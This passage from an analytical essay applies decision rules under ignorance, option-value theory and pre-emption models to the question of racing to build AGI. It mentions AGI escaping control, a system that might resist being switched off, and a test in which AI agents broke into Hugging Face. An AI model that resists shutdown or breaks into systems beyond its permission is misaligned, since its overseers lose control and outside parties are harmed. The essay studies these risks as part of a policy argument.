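So the argument needs AGI to be only partly unpredictable. Its advocate doesn't have to know what AGI will do to science, work, war and politics, or how its holder will respond. But the advocate does have to predict that AGI will bring power, and that this power will go to whoever builds AGI first rather than to the system itself. How large the first builder's lead would be, and whether it would last, are separate questions. The four versions of the argument require different predictions.

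| Version | What it has to predict | What it can leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Being first is better in every outcome, including any that nobody has listed | Which outcome will occur |
| Regret | The worst loss from holding back is greater than the worst loss from racing | How likely either loss is |
| Control | The first developer can steer or stop its system | What it will need to steer towards, and when it should stop |
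| Steward | The system will act on its builder's values, and these are better than a rival's | What those values will recommend in a changed world |

Unpredictability adds little to the dominance version. If being first were better in every outcome, someone who knew which outcome was coming would have just as good a reason to race. Unpredictability does strengthen the control version, but that version also relies most directly on the developer being able to predict its own system. Aschenbrenner's leader, who spends six months of a two-year lead on safety work, has to know before the pause begins that the system it has already built will stay under control until the pause ends.

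## Choosing when no probabilities can be given

A government whose advisers can't agree on the chance of a catastrophe still has to decide whether to join the race for AGI. In the 1940s and 1950s, mathematicians and economists proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities, which Luce and Raiffa surveyed in *Games and Decisions* (1957). Anyone who believes AGI is unpredictable can use these rules to decide whether to race.

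### Four rules and an example

Suppose AGI could turn out in three ways: whoever builds it first controls the future, its benefits spread to everybody no matter who built it, or AGI built in a hurry escapes control and causes a disaster. We can either race or hold back. The payoffs below are only an illustration.

| | Winner controls | Benefits spread | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 | 5 | −100 |
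| Hold back, if the disaster is avoidable | −10 | 6 | 0 |
| Hold back, if the disaster is unavoidable | −10 | 6 | −100 |

If the winner controls the future, racing gives us that control and holding back gives it to a rival. If the benefits spread anyway, holding back is slightly better because racing wastes some money. Holding back prevents the disaster if only our racing would cause it, but not if the rival would cause it anyway.

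Someone following the principle of indifference, also called the principle of insufficient reason, gives outcomes equal probabilities when they have no more reason to expect one than another, then picks the option with the best average. Racing averages (10 + 5 − 100)/3, or about −28. Holding back averages about −1 if the disaster is avoidable and about −35 if it is unavoidable.

Maximin, which the mathematician Abraham Wald proposed in 1945, is more pessimistic. Someone who follows it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of racing is −100. The worst outcome of holding back is −10 if the disaster is avoidable, and −100 if it isn't.

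The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Sinn (1980), in a defence of equal weighting, credits the rule to Niehans in 1948 and Savage in 1951. An option's regret in each column is the best value in that column minus the option's own value. If the winner controls the future, holding back has a value of −10 and racing has a value of 10, so holding back has a regret of 20.

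The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism in a discussion paper of February 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The decision-maker chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for the best outcome, gives the rest of the weight to the worst, and ignores everything in between. With a weight of one half, racing scores (10 − 100)/2, or −45.

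| Rule | Avoidable disaster | Unavoidable disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (average) | Race −28, hold back −1: hold back | Race −28, hold back −35: race |
| Maximin (worst payoff) | Race −100, hold back −10: hold back | Both −100: tie |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | Race 100, hold back 20: hold back | Race 1, hold back 20: race |
| Hurwicz, with equal weight on best and worst | Race −45, hold back −2: hold back | Race −45, hold back −47: race |

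A stricter form of maximin breaks ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) derives this rule from axioms. The next-worst outcomes are 5 for racing and −10 for holding back, so this rule favours racing too. If the disaster were avoidable, someone using Hurwicz's rule would race only if they were optimistic enough to give the best outcome more than about 96 per cent of the weight.

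Almost every rule gives one answer if the disaster is avoidable and the opposite answer if it isn't, even though we know equally little about which outcome will occur in both cases. The answer depends on premise 4, that trying to be first does not itself make the consequences much worse. We can't infer whether that premise is true from our ignorance of the outcome.

Some advocates of racing would object that −10 greatly understates how bad losing would be. If the disaster is avoidable, someone who minimises regret would race only if the value of losing were below −90. The threshold is −91 with equal weights and −100 under maximin. So an advocate who relies on any of these three rules has to believe that living under a rival's AGI would be about as bad as the disaster. Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, may well believe this, but that belief requires a firm view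 of what a rival's victory would be like.

Zuckerberg's argument about overspending fits minimax regret well if the possible outcomes don't include disaster. If the only possibilities are that the winner controls the future or that the benefits spread, the largest regret is 1 from racing and 20 from holding back. He was comparing wasted money with his company's lost position, and the comparison may be sound for that purpose. But adding an avoidable disaster raises the largest regret from racing to 100, so a fear of being left behind is not enough to justify racing under minimax regret.

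### Dominance when the choice affects the outcome

The dominance version needs none of these rules if racing dominates holding back. It doesn't in the example, because holding back scores 6 and racing scores 5 if the benefits spread. If both scored 5 there, racing would dominate if the disaster is unavoidable, but not if it is avoidable, because racing is then worse by 100 in the last column.

Careless column labels can hide this difference. If the last column means "a disaster happens", then −100 goes in both cells, because a disaster is just as bad whether we raced or held back. Racing then seems to dominate, even if it is the only thing that could cause the disaster. The student who went to the cinema made the same mistake when he compared his evenings under "pass" and "fail".

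Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice with probabilities, avoids the mistake by letting the probabilities depend on the act. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) describes a version in which one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability if one takes the act. In its example, someone choosing a career has a 10 per cent chance of success as a musician if they go to music school and a 99 per cent chance of success as a lawyer if they go to law school.

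Suppose that a disaster has a 30 per cent chance if we race and a 10 per cent chance if we hold back, and that the other two outcomes are equally likely otherwise. Using the mislabelled table, with both options paying 5 if the benefits spread, the expected payoffs are

racing: 0.35 × 10 + 0.35 × 5 − 0.30 × 100 = −24.75

holding back: 0.45 × (−10) + 0.45 × 5 − 0.10 × 100 = −12.25.

Holding back is better, even though racing is at least as good in every scenario. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent when holding back, racing becomes the worse choice once it raises that chance above about 18 per cent.

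Another option is to keep reasoning column by column but label the columns with facts that our choice can't change. The disaster column in the original table stands for one such fact, that AGI built in a hurry would escape control. Holding back scores 0 in that column if it means nobody builds AGI in a hurry, so we can't fill in the cell without knowing whether the rival would hurry anyway.

If nobody knows whether holding back would avoid the disaster, we can put the avoidable and unavoidable disasters in separate columns. Racing scores 10, 5, −100 and −100, and holding back scores −10, 6, 0 and −100. The average is about −46 for racing and −26 for holding back. The largest regret is 100 for racing and 20 for holding back. Maximin gives a tie, and comparing the next-worst outcomes breaks it in favour of holding back. So if we are ignorant about premise 4 as well, that ignorance counts against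 racing in this example.

An advocate can improve on this by estimating what the rival will do. If the three original outcomes are equally likely, racing has the higher average when the chance that the rival would cause the disaster anyway is above 81 per cent. There may be evidence for such an estimate, because a rival has reasons for what it does. Luce and Raiffa treated games separately because all the uncertainty in a game comes from other players' unknown decisions, and a player can narrow it by thinking about what the others want. Formal models of shared disasters show that a rival that also fears the disaster may stop.

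### Equal probabilities and Hinton's 50 per cent

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has used equal weighting. He told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that he puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 50 per cent "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number" (Garton Ash, *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)*, 2026). When CBS asked him for the chance of this in March 2023, he laughed and said that it was somewhere between nought and 100 per cent (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, 2023). In 2024 he put the risk at "more than 50 percent" (If Anyone Builds It, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*).

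The answer from 2023 describes having no clue better than 50 per cent does. A person who believes that extinction is as likely as survival should make enormous sacrifices to avoid it, whereas someone who can't narrow the range from 0 to 100 per cent doesn't yet have a number to act on. When people quote Hinton's 50 per cent alongside estimates that other researchers reached by argument, they make a figure that only expresses ignorance look like evidence.

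His figure also depends on counting only two outcomes, extinction and survival. Had he counted survival under human control and survival under machine control separately, the same reasoning would have given him one third. Greaves illustrates the problem in *Cluelessness* (2016) with an example in which you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that each book has a cover of a single colour. The chance of a red book is one half if the possibilities are red and not red, but one divided by the number of colours if each colour is a separate possibility. There is also no natural list of colours, since turquoise may or may not count as different from blue and green.

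The same thing happens in the race. Take the avoidable disaster, where equal weights favoured holding back by a wide margin, and suppose that the winner could control the future in six ways: by force, through trade, by setting technical standards, by rationing chips, through propaganda, or by a mixture of these. With a column for each of these, one for the spread of benefits and one for the disaster, there are eight columns of equal weight. Racing now averages (6 × 10 + 5 − 100)/8, or about −4.4, and holding back averages (6 × −10 + 6 + 0)/8, or about −6.8. Racing is now the better choice, although we have learned nothing new about AGI. With only five ways, holding back would still have been slightly better. An opponent of racing could reverse this result by listing several kinds of disaster.

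Repeating a column doesn't affect a choice made by maximin or minimax regret, because it changes neither the worst payoff nor the largest regret. But these rules have other faults. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first option, giving up the chance of 15 to avoid the risk of getting 5 instead of 6.

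Someone who minimises regret may reverse her choice between two options because of a third that she would never take. Suppose that we could also launch a crash programme, with payoffs of 95 if the winner controls the future, 5 if the benefits spread, and −200 if there is an avoidable disaster. Her largest regret from the crash programme would be 200, so she rejects it. But its payoff of 95 raises her largest regret from holding back to 105, while her largest regret from racing stays at 100, so she switches from holding back to racing. Zhao's course notes, *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*, list this failure among the results of axioms that the mathematician John Milnor proposed. Under another of these axioms, someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting a coin toss decide between them. In Zhao's list, only equal weighting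 satisfies it. Cordone (2024) teaches that no rule for choice under ignorance can have all the properties we would want.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz concludes that we shouldn't use rules for choosing without probabilities. He thinks a decision-maker can always assign probabilities to the possible states, and that the badness of these rules helps explain why. Savage himself later developed the theory in which people choose by their subjective probabilities, and Sinn called this the most widely accepted approach.

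If Schwarz is right, an advocate of racing can't avoid giving a number for disaster. In the example with an avoidable disaster, suppose that the other two outcomes are equally likely if the disaster doesn't occur. Racing is then better only if the probability of disaster is below about 8.7 per cent. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer for extinction or a similar loss was slightly above that threshold and a quarter of the answers were far below it, so informed people could disagree about whether to race. (The researchers gave a chance for AI in general, and the chance for AGI built in a hurry could well be higher.)

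### Whether unknown effects cancel out

An advocate of racing might reply that we don't need to list the outcomes. On this view, being first brings some advantages we can foresee, and the effects we can't foresee cancel out because they are as likely to be good as bad.

Philosophers have examined this reasoning in a more general form. James Lenman argued in 2000 that consequences can't guide our choices, because we are ignorant of nearly all of them. Greaves considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then get where they are going slightly later, and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay will probably change which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of the help. These effects can easily be larger than the good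 of helping someone across the road, and there are more of them in each generation.

Greaves argues that such effects don't cancel out. If each one adds or subtracts the same amount with equal probability, the running total is a random walk, and its average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. A hundred times as many effects would leave the total about ten times as far from zero, on average.

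Our expectations do cancel, however. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. We should find the two equally likely, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value. Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which the bookshelf example seems to refute. Greaves replies that the example refutes only an unrestricted form. Doctors and statisticians rely on restricted forms whenever they start from a neutral assumption about a treatment and update it with evidence. A patient who rejected all of these forms would have no reason to believe a test result.

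She accepts that other cases, which she calls complex, are harder. In these, we have some reasons to think that one act would tend to have much better unforeseen effects, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is donating money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The arguments are not symmetrical, so we cannot simply assume that they balance.

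The race to AGI is a complex case. A developer that gets ahead might set safer standards that others follow, but its effort to get ahead might threaten rivals and make them hurry and skip tests. We can ignore the race's effects on who happens to meet whom, but not its effects on safety, which are in dispute.

Greaves explores the idea that someone in a complex case should use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Under what she calls the liberal criterion, an act is permissible unless some other act is better on every probability in the set. Under the restrictive criterion, it is permissible only if no other act is better on any of them. If a government's set of probabilities for an avoidable disaster runs from 1 to 25 per cent, racing would be better at the low end and holding back would be better at the high end. The liberal criterion would permit both options, and the restrictive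 criterion would permit neither. Either way, the government would have no basis for concluding that it should race.

Other writers think Lenman was too pessimistic. *Clues for consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that we have good reason to believe some patterns of action tend to turn out better than others. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that large stakes we can't see do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. These replies are strongest where we have experience of similar acts. We have plenty of experience of hurried engineering, but none of earlier races to AGI. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), however, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. If so, an advocate of racing couldn't safely ignore even the trivial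 effects.

### The precautionary principle

Many people draw the opposite lesson from ignorance and think we should avoid activities whose dangers are unknown. This is the idea behind the precautionary principle. Scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at the 1998 Wingspread conference wrote a version under which people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. Critics call the principle empty, extreme or irrational.

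The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version in *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004). He proposes that we follow maximin only under conditions he takes from John Rawls, which are that we lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains we would give up, and face outcomes we can't accept. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later added that the threats must be realistic. He thinks climate change plausibly meets the conditions, partly because stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2 per cent of world production, a small amount compared with a possible catastrophe.

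It is less clear that AGI does. Anyone who argues from unpredictability has already granted that reliable probabilities are missing. The surveys suggest that many researchers regard disaster as a realistic threat, and human extinction is as unacceptable as an outcome can be. But people who expect AGI to cure most diseases care a great deal about the gains. Holding back might only postpone those gains and give people time to learn more, but someone who is ill now could still object to the delay.

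The fallback option must also be acceptable. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could make his own values permanent, so he would say that holding back risks an unacceptable outcome too. If the disaster is unavoidable, the worst outcome is the same whatever we do, so maximin gives us no reason to hold back. Gardiner's principle therefore supports holding back only if doing so would avert the disaster and losing the race would be tolerable.

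Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks and the principle would forbid both. Defenders reply that the principle applies only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This reply works better for a suspect chemical than for AGI, where each side says the other's policy could be catastrophic. Before using the principle, the two sides would have to agree on whether to class conquest by a rival with extinction or with the ordinary drawbacks of caution. Gardiner notes that critics often dispute only whether his conditions are met, which is the main dispute about AGI.

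Martin Peterson makes a more technical objection. He claims to prove that any serious formulation of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Alan Randall answered that the proof assumes people have a complete list of outcomes, a complete ranking of them, and at least their relative likelihoods, which they don't have in the situations the principle is meant for. This answer may not be enough, because Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) extends results like Peterson's to cases where probabilities are deeply uncertain and people can't measure values on one scale.

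There is also a dispute about whether maximin captures what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that a handful of practices from navigation fit our intuitions better than his single rule. Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake that might be saved by adding iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink the water. The harm to animals counts −5 and the death of the lake −12. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would save the lake or make no difference, because the lake will either recover or die anyway. The worst result is −17 if people treat the lake, since it could die and the animals be harmed, and −12 if they don't, so maximin favours leaving it alone. But the largest regret is 7 from leaving it alone and 5 from treating it, so minimax regret favours treating it. Hansson thinks that leaving the lake alone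 is the precautionary choice. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

Buchak proposes an alternative that gives extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring good ones. Her rule starts with an option's worst payoff and adds each further improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. For a cautious person, the function might be the square of the probability. In her career example, succeeding as a musician is worth 10 and succeeding as a lawyer is worth 1. Music school has a slightly higher expected utility than law school (1 compared with 0.99), but the cautious person values music school at 0.1 and law school at 0.98.

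Dividing up the outcomes is less likely to change such a person's choice. With an avoidable disaster and eight equally likely columns, the plain average favoured racing, but she holds back, because her values are about −17 for racing and −9 for holding back. Buchak also argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should be as cautious as any reasonable person could be. She had climate policy and future generations in mind, but a developer of AGI would also be choosing for people it has never consulted. This kind of caution can still favour racing. If the disaster is unavoidable and the three original outcomes are equally likely, the cautious person's values are about −53 for racing and −58 for holding back.

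## The value of waiting, with and without a rival

The rules for choosing under ignorance treat racing or holding back as a choice we make once. But a developer that holds back this year can still build AGI next year, perhaps knowing more about it. Economists have a well-developed theory of when to take an irreversible step. In its simplest form, the theory favours waiting over racing, and we gain more by waiting when the results are harder to foresee.

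### Waiting before an irreversible step

The theory began with decisions about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. The owner can still build later on land left wild today, but can't turn a built-up area back into wilderness. If more information will arrive, leaving the land alone has extra value because the owner can use that information when deciding whether to build. This is true even for an owner who cares only about the average result. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

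Arrow and Fisher's extra value became known as quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information we gain by putting off an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. We would have nothing to learn if we already knew the result, and no need to wait if we could try the step and then undo it. Waiting without learning anything would only delay us.

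Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). The usual rule was to invest whenever the expected returns exceed the cost. But this compares investing now with never investing, and a company can often invest later. It should therefore hold out for a better return than the usual rule requires, and hold out longer the more uncertain the returns are. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examined how the value of this option to wait relates to the option value of wild land.

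Building AGI may be irreversible. A developer might be able to switch its system off, but it couldn't make everyone forget how to build one, and a system that had escaped control might resist being switched off. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, so a decision about whether to wait has to count them. The OECD points out that we may be unable to recover either the benefits we give up or the costs we incur. People who die this year can't benefit from a cure that AGI finds next year, and Aschenbrenner fears that a country that falls behind will stay behind.

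### A two-period example

Suppose, for illustration, that building AGI now brings a gain of 100 or a loss of 80, at even odds. On average, building now is worth (100 − 80)/2, or 10. If we wait a year, we learn which it would be, but the delay cuts any gain or loss by a tenth. We then build only if we would gain, so waiting is worth (90 + 0)/2, or 45, on average.

If the outcome is less predictable, with a gain of 200 or a loss of 180, building now is still worth 10. But waiting is then worth 90, because we can take the larger gain and avoid the larger loss.

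The case for waiting doesn't depend on the odds being even. With the first pair of payoffs, building now is better only if the chance of a good outcome is above 89 per cent. Maximin also favours waiting, because the worst result of waiting is 0, compared with −80 for building now. Minimax regret does too, because the largest regret from waiting is 10, compared with 80 from building now.

Now suppose that a rival may build AGI while we wait, which would leave us with nothing. If the chance of that is p, waiting is worth 45(1 − p), and building now is better only if p is above 78 per cent. With the wider spread, waiting is worth 90(1 − p), and the threshold rises to 89 per cent.

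We might also suffer if the rival's system fails. Suppose we still get nothing if it succeeds, but lose the full 80 if it fails. Waiting is then worth 45(1 − p) − 40p, and building now is better once p is above 41 per cent. With the wider spread, the threshold is 44 per cent. If we kept widening the spread while keeping the value of building now at 10, the threshold would never rise above about 47 per cent.

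| | Gain 100 or lose 80 | Gain 200 or lose 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of building now | 10 | 10 |
| Value of waiting, with no rival | 45 | 90 |
| Value of waiting, with no rival and nothing learned | 9 | 9 |
| Build now if the rival's chance of going first is above | 78% | 89% |
| The same, if we also suffer the rival's failure | 41% | 44% |

The spread between gain and loss represents outcome uncertainty, and widening it makes waiting more attractive with or without a rival. Race uncertainty and rival uncertainty affect the decision through p. Someone who wants us to build now therefore has to argue that a rival is likely to get there first. Adding that nobody knows what AGI will bring doesn't help this case.

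Minimax regret gives a different answer. Once there is a rival, the largest regret from waiting is 100, because AGI might have turned out well and the rival might have built it first. The largest regret from building now is still 80, so someone who follows this rule builds now. That choice doesn't depend on how likely the rival is to move first, and would be the same if the chance were one in a thousand.

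### What waiting has to teach

If we learn nothing while we wait, we face the same gamble a year later with every payoff a tenth smaller. Waiting is then worth 9 and building now is worth 10, so we should build now even without a rival. Waiting was worth 45 in the example, and 36 of that came from the information.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information we gain is imperfect. Suppose that a year's research gives us a test of whether AGI would turn out well or badly, that the test is equally accurate in both cases, and that we build only if the result is favourable. With no rival, waiting is better if the test is right more than 57 per cent of the time. If there is an even chance that a rival will go first and leave us nothing, the required accuracy rises to about 69 per cent.

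The value of waiting depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Some knowledge about AGI might come this way, from safety research or from studying weaker systems. The Hugging Face incident, for example, taught people something about AI agents. But if Yampolskiy is right that some behaviour appears only when a system runs, we can learn part of what we want to know only by building the system. Dixit and Pindyck described investments that reveal information about their own costs. Uncertainty can speed up such investments, as Mason and Weeds (2009) mention in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*.

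So the case for delay depends on what people do with the time. A pause in which developers just stop work would be close to the version worth 9. A pause could be worth much more if they used it to test the systems they have, or to build the next one in small steps that they can still reverse. Aschenbrenner's plan for a leader to spend six months of its lead on safety also depends on those months producing new knowledge.

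### How fear of a rival brings the first move forward

In the example, p was a fixed number. But the rival is also deciding whether to wait, and its decision depends partly on what it expects us to do. Suppose it faces the same payoffs we do, and if both sides build at the same time, each has an even chance of finishing first. Each can then expect 5 if both build now and 22.5 if both wait. If only one builds now, it can expect 10 and the other gets nothing.

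This is a stag hunt, and waiting is better for us if we think the rival is more than about 29 per cent likely to wait. With the wider spread, that threshold falls to 12.5 per cent, so more unpredictable outcomes make it easier for both sides to wait. If neither side learned anything by waiting, each could expect only 4.5 when both waited, and building now would be better whatever the other did.

Real rivals can watch each other and choose when to move. This can lead to pre-emption, in which one side moves earlier than it would like so that the other can't move first. In Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's classic 1985 analysis of pre-emption, two firms can adopt a new technology, nothing is uncertain, and each firm sees immediately when the other adopts.

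Suppose two firms are choosing when to move. Going first is worth most in year ten, when it is worth 20, and going second is always worth 8. Neither firm can safely wait until year ten, because the other would move in year nine. But then it would be better to move in year eight, and so on back to the year when going first is also worth only 8. Neither firm would move earlier, because going second would be better. Fudenberg and Tirole called this rent equalisation. By hurrying to be first, the firms lose the entire advantage of 12 that going first in year ten would have had over going second.

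Even if the prize for coming first is large, two equal rivals can hurry until it is no longer worth having. This is a problem for premise 3 of the argument from unpredictability, that whoever is first will be better placed. The result doesn't fully apply to the AGI race, which has more than two participants. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, points out that with three or more firms the payoffs may be unequal, and that a more efficient firm would do better than its rival.

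Weeds combined pre-emption with uncertainty. In her model, two identical firms can each pay a one-time fixed cost to start research towards the same patent. Once a firm has started, it has the same chance of success in every period, and the first to succeed gets the patent's full value. That value rises and falls unpredictably. Both firms know all of this and see each other's moves.

The model has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, a firm starts early because it fears its rival, the rival starts later, and both do badly. In the other, both firms wait for a higher patent value than a firm with no rival would require, up to twice as high, and then start together. Each waits because starting would provoke the other to start too. Weeds compares the waiting firms to long-distance runners, who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one breaks away near the end.

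In her numerical results, the firms are more likely to hold back together when the patent's value is more volatile, and less likely to when research succeeds quickly. If research succeeds almost at once, the leader starts as soon as it can break even and gives up its whole option value. A developer that expects one more round of work to produce AGI is close to this case, whereas one that expects decades of work has less to fear from a rival starting early. But rushing remains an equilibrium even when both firms would do better by waiting, so each still needs some confidence that the other will wait.

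When two rival firms hold off on research for fear of setting off a race, they can wait longer than is best for them and then do too much research at once. If they planned together, they would start one project earlier and keep the second in reserve until the patent became more valuable.

Mason and Weeds asked directly whether more uncertainty can bring the first move forward. In their model, an investment costs a fixed sum and yields an income that fluctuates at random. Each of two investors waits until the income that a sole investor would earn reaches some trigger level. With no rival and no average growth in income, the trigger is the break-even level multiplied by β/(β − 1), where

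β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility of the income, or how much it fluctuates. As σ rises, β falls towards 1 and the trigger rises without limit.

The table applies their formulas to the values from one of their examples. The investment costs 10 and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so an income of 0.5 a year breaks even. When the second investor enters, the first loses a quarter of its income, and the second earns half of what a sole investor would.

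| Volatility | Trigger with no rival | Trigger for the first of two rivals | Trigger for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 2.13 | 0.81 | 4.27 |
| 100% | 5.96 | 1.17 | 11.92 |
| Rising without limit | no limit | approaches 2 | no limit |

A rival makes the first investor move much sooner at every level of volatility. More uncertainty still makes it wait longer, but far less so than if it were alone. The limit of 2 depends on the first investor's lasting advantage over the second once both have invested, and a larger advantage lowers it.

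Mason and Weeds found an exception. Greater uncertainty can lower the first investor's trigger if that investor gains from the second's later arrival, as the first seller of a new kind of product might when others help to popularise it. In an earlier version from 2005, *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, they explained that uncertainty may then raise the value of leading more than the value of following, so the leader has to act sooner to avoid losing its place. In the case they illustrated, the trigger fell by only less than 1 per cent, and only at low volatility. The exception also requires the leader to benefit from its rival's success, and most people who want to win the AGI race believe the reverse.

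So pre-emption can justify moving sooner than we would like, but in these models the reason is the advantage of being first. Uncertainty about the value of the prize still favours delay, except in that one small case.

The models also assume more favourable conditions than AGI may offer. Both investors know the volatility, so they face risk rather than ignorance, and neither can lose more than its stake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) have since modelled races in which a disaster would strike both sides.

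Waiting together is also easier when each side can see whether the other has moved. These investors can, but governments would have to set up ways to do so. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* recommends registries of computing power, licensing and audits of facilities, because a government that can't see what its own AI industry is doing can't prove to a rival that it is holding back. RAND's researchers also found that verification becomes less effective as AGI seems to get closer, since less time remains to punish a cheat. If they are right, states that may later want to wait together have to start preparing well beforehand.

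### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists faced a similar problem in the summer of 1942, when Robert Oppenheimer brought a small group of them to Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the bomb's heat would make the nitrogen in the air fuse, and that the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists believed they were in a race with Germany.

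Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran this part of the American project. Compton wrote in his memoirs that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending human life, and that work on the bomb should not go ahead unless the physicists could rule out the disaster. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he would have stopped if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, later disputed that they left any such chance.

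Bethe had quickly found that the reaction was extremely unlikely, and the work continued. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report of 1946. Hot air loses energy as radiation, so a nuclear fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the air loses it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the physicists made assumptions that favoured ignition. They still found that the air would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it. They needed only to show that the energy could not be enough, not to predict the explosion exactly. Even so, they recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

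Here people did learn before taking an irreversible step in the middle of a race, but learning barely slowed them down. A few theorists could do the calculation while everyone else carried on, and the first test explosion was still three years away. In terms of the example, they got the information without giving a rival any more time, so they didn't have to weigh its value against p. The case shows that a race can leave time to learn, but it is poor evidence that people will wait when waiting would lose them their lead, since Compton never had to act on his threshold.

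Stopping might also have achieved little even if the danger had been real, since Germany might have gone ahead. The Germans had at least considered the danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly stay under control, and getting no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler disliked the idea that the earth might turn into a glowing star under his rule.

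A calculation can also be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Nobody has a calculation for AGI like the one for nitrogen, which used known physics to put a limit on the worst case. The physicists also knew that the dangerous moment would be the explosion, so they could do everything else first. An AI developer may not know which step is irreversible, and that step could come during training or testing, before anybody has decided to use the system. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

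### Staying in the race without having to win it

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose another way for the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AGI takes, and to leave its leaders with as many long-term choices as possible. They don't offer a plan for winning the race or slowing it down. They think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to get AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious danger to American security.

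Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that the rival has less to gain from attacking. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that can retaliate after a first strike has less need to strike first. In RAND's podcast episode *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger explained that because the race is about expectations of the future, countries may misunderstand each other and act unpredictably out of fears they have created for themselves.

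In effect, the proposal raises the value of coming second. In the first version of the example with a rival, the rival's success left us nothing and its failure did us no harm. If resilience means that we still get 20 when the rival succeeds, being beaten is worth 10 to us on average, the same as building now. Building now is then never better than waiting, however likely the rival is to go first. In Mason and Weeds's model, too, a better payoff for the second investor weakens the competition to be first.

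Aschenbrenner would reply that no preparation could save a country from a rival with superintelligence. If he is right, coming second is still worth nothing, and the pressure to be first is unchanged. Frelinger and Mueller's argument holds only if the leader's advantage is small enough, or takes effect slowly enough, for defences to keep up.

Their strategy also helps more if a rival succeeds than if it fails. Suppose resilience still gives us 20 if the rival succeeds, but we lose the full 80 if its system fails. The threshold for building now rises only from 41 to 47 per cent. If resilience also halved our loss from the rival's failure, the threshold would be about 64 per cent, but that requires defences that work against a system its own builder couldn't control.

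## What the first to build AGI would gain, and for how long

Both the pressure to move early and the chances that Frelinger and Mueller's plan will succeed depend on how much the leader gains. According to premise 3, whoever is first will be better placed. How much better, and for how long, depends partly on what people mean by "first".

### Four ways of being first

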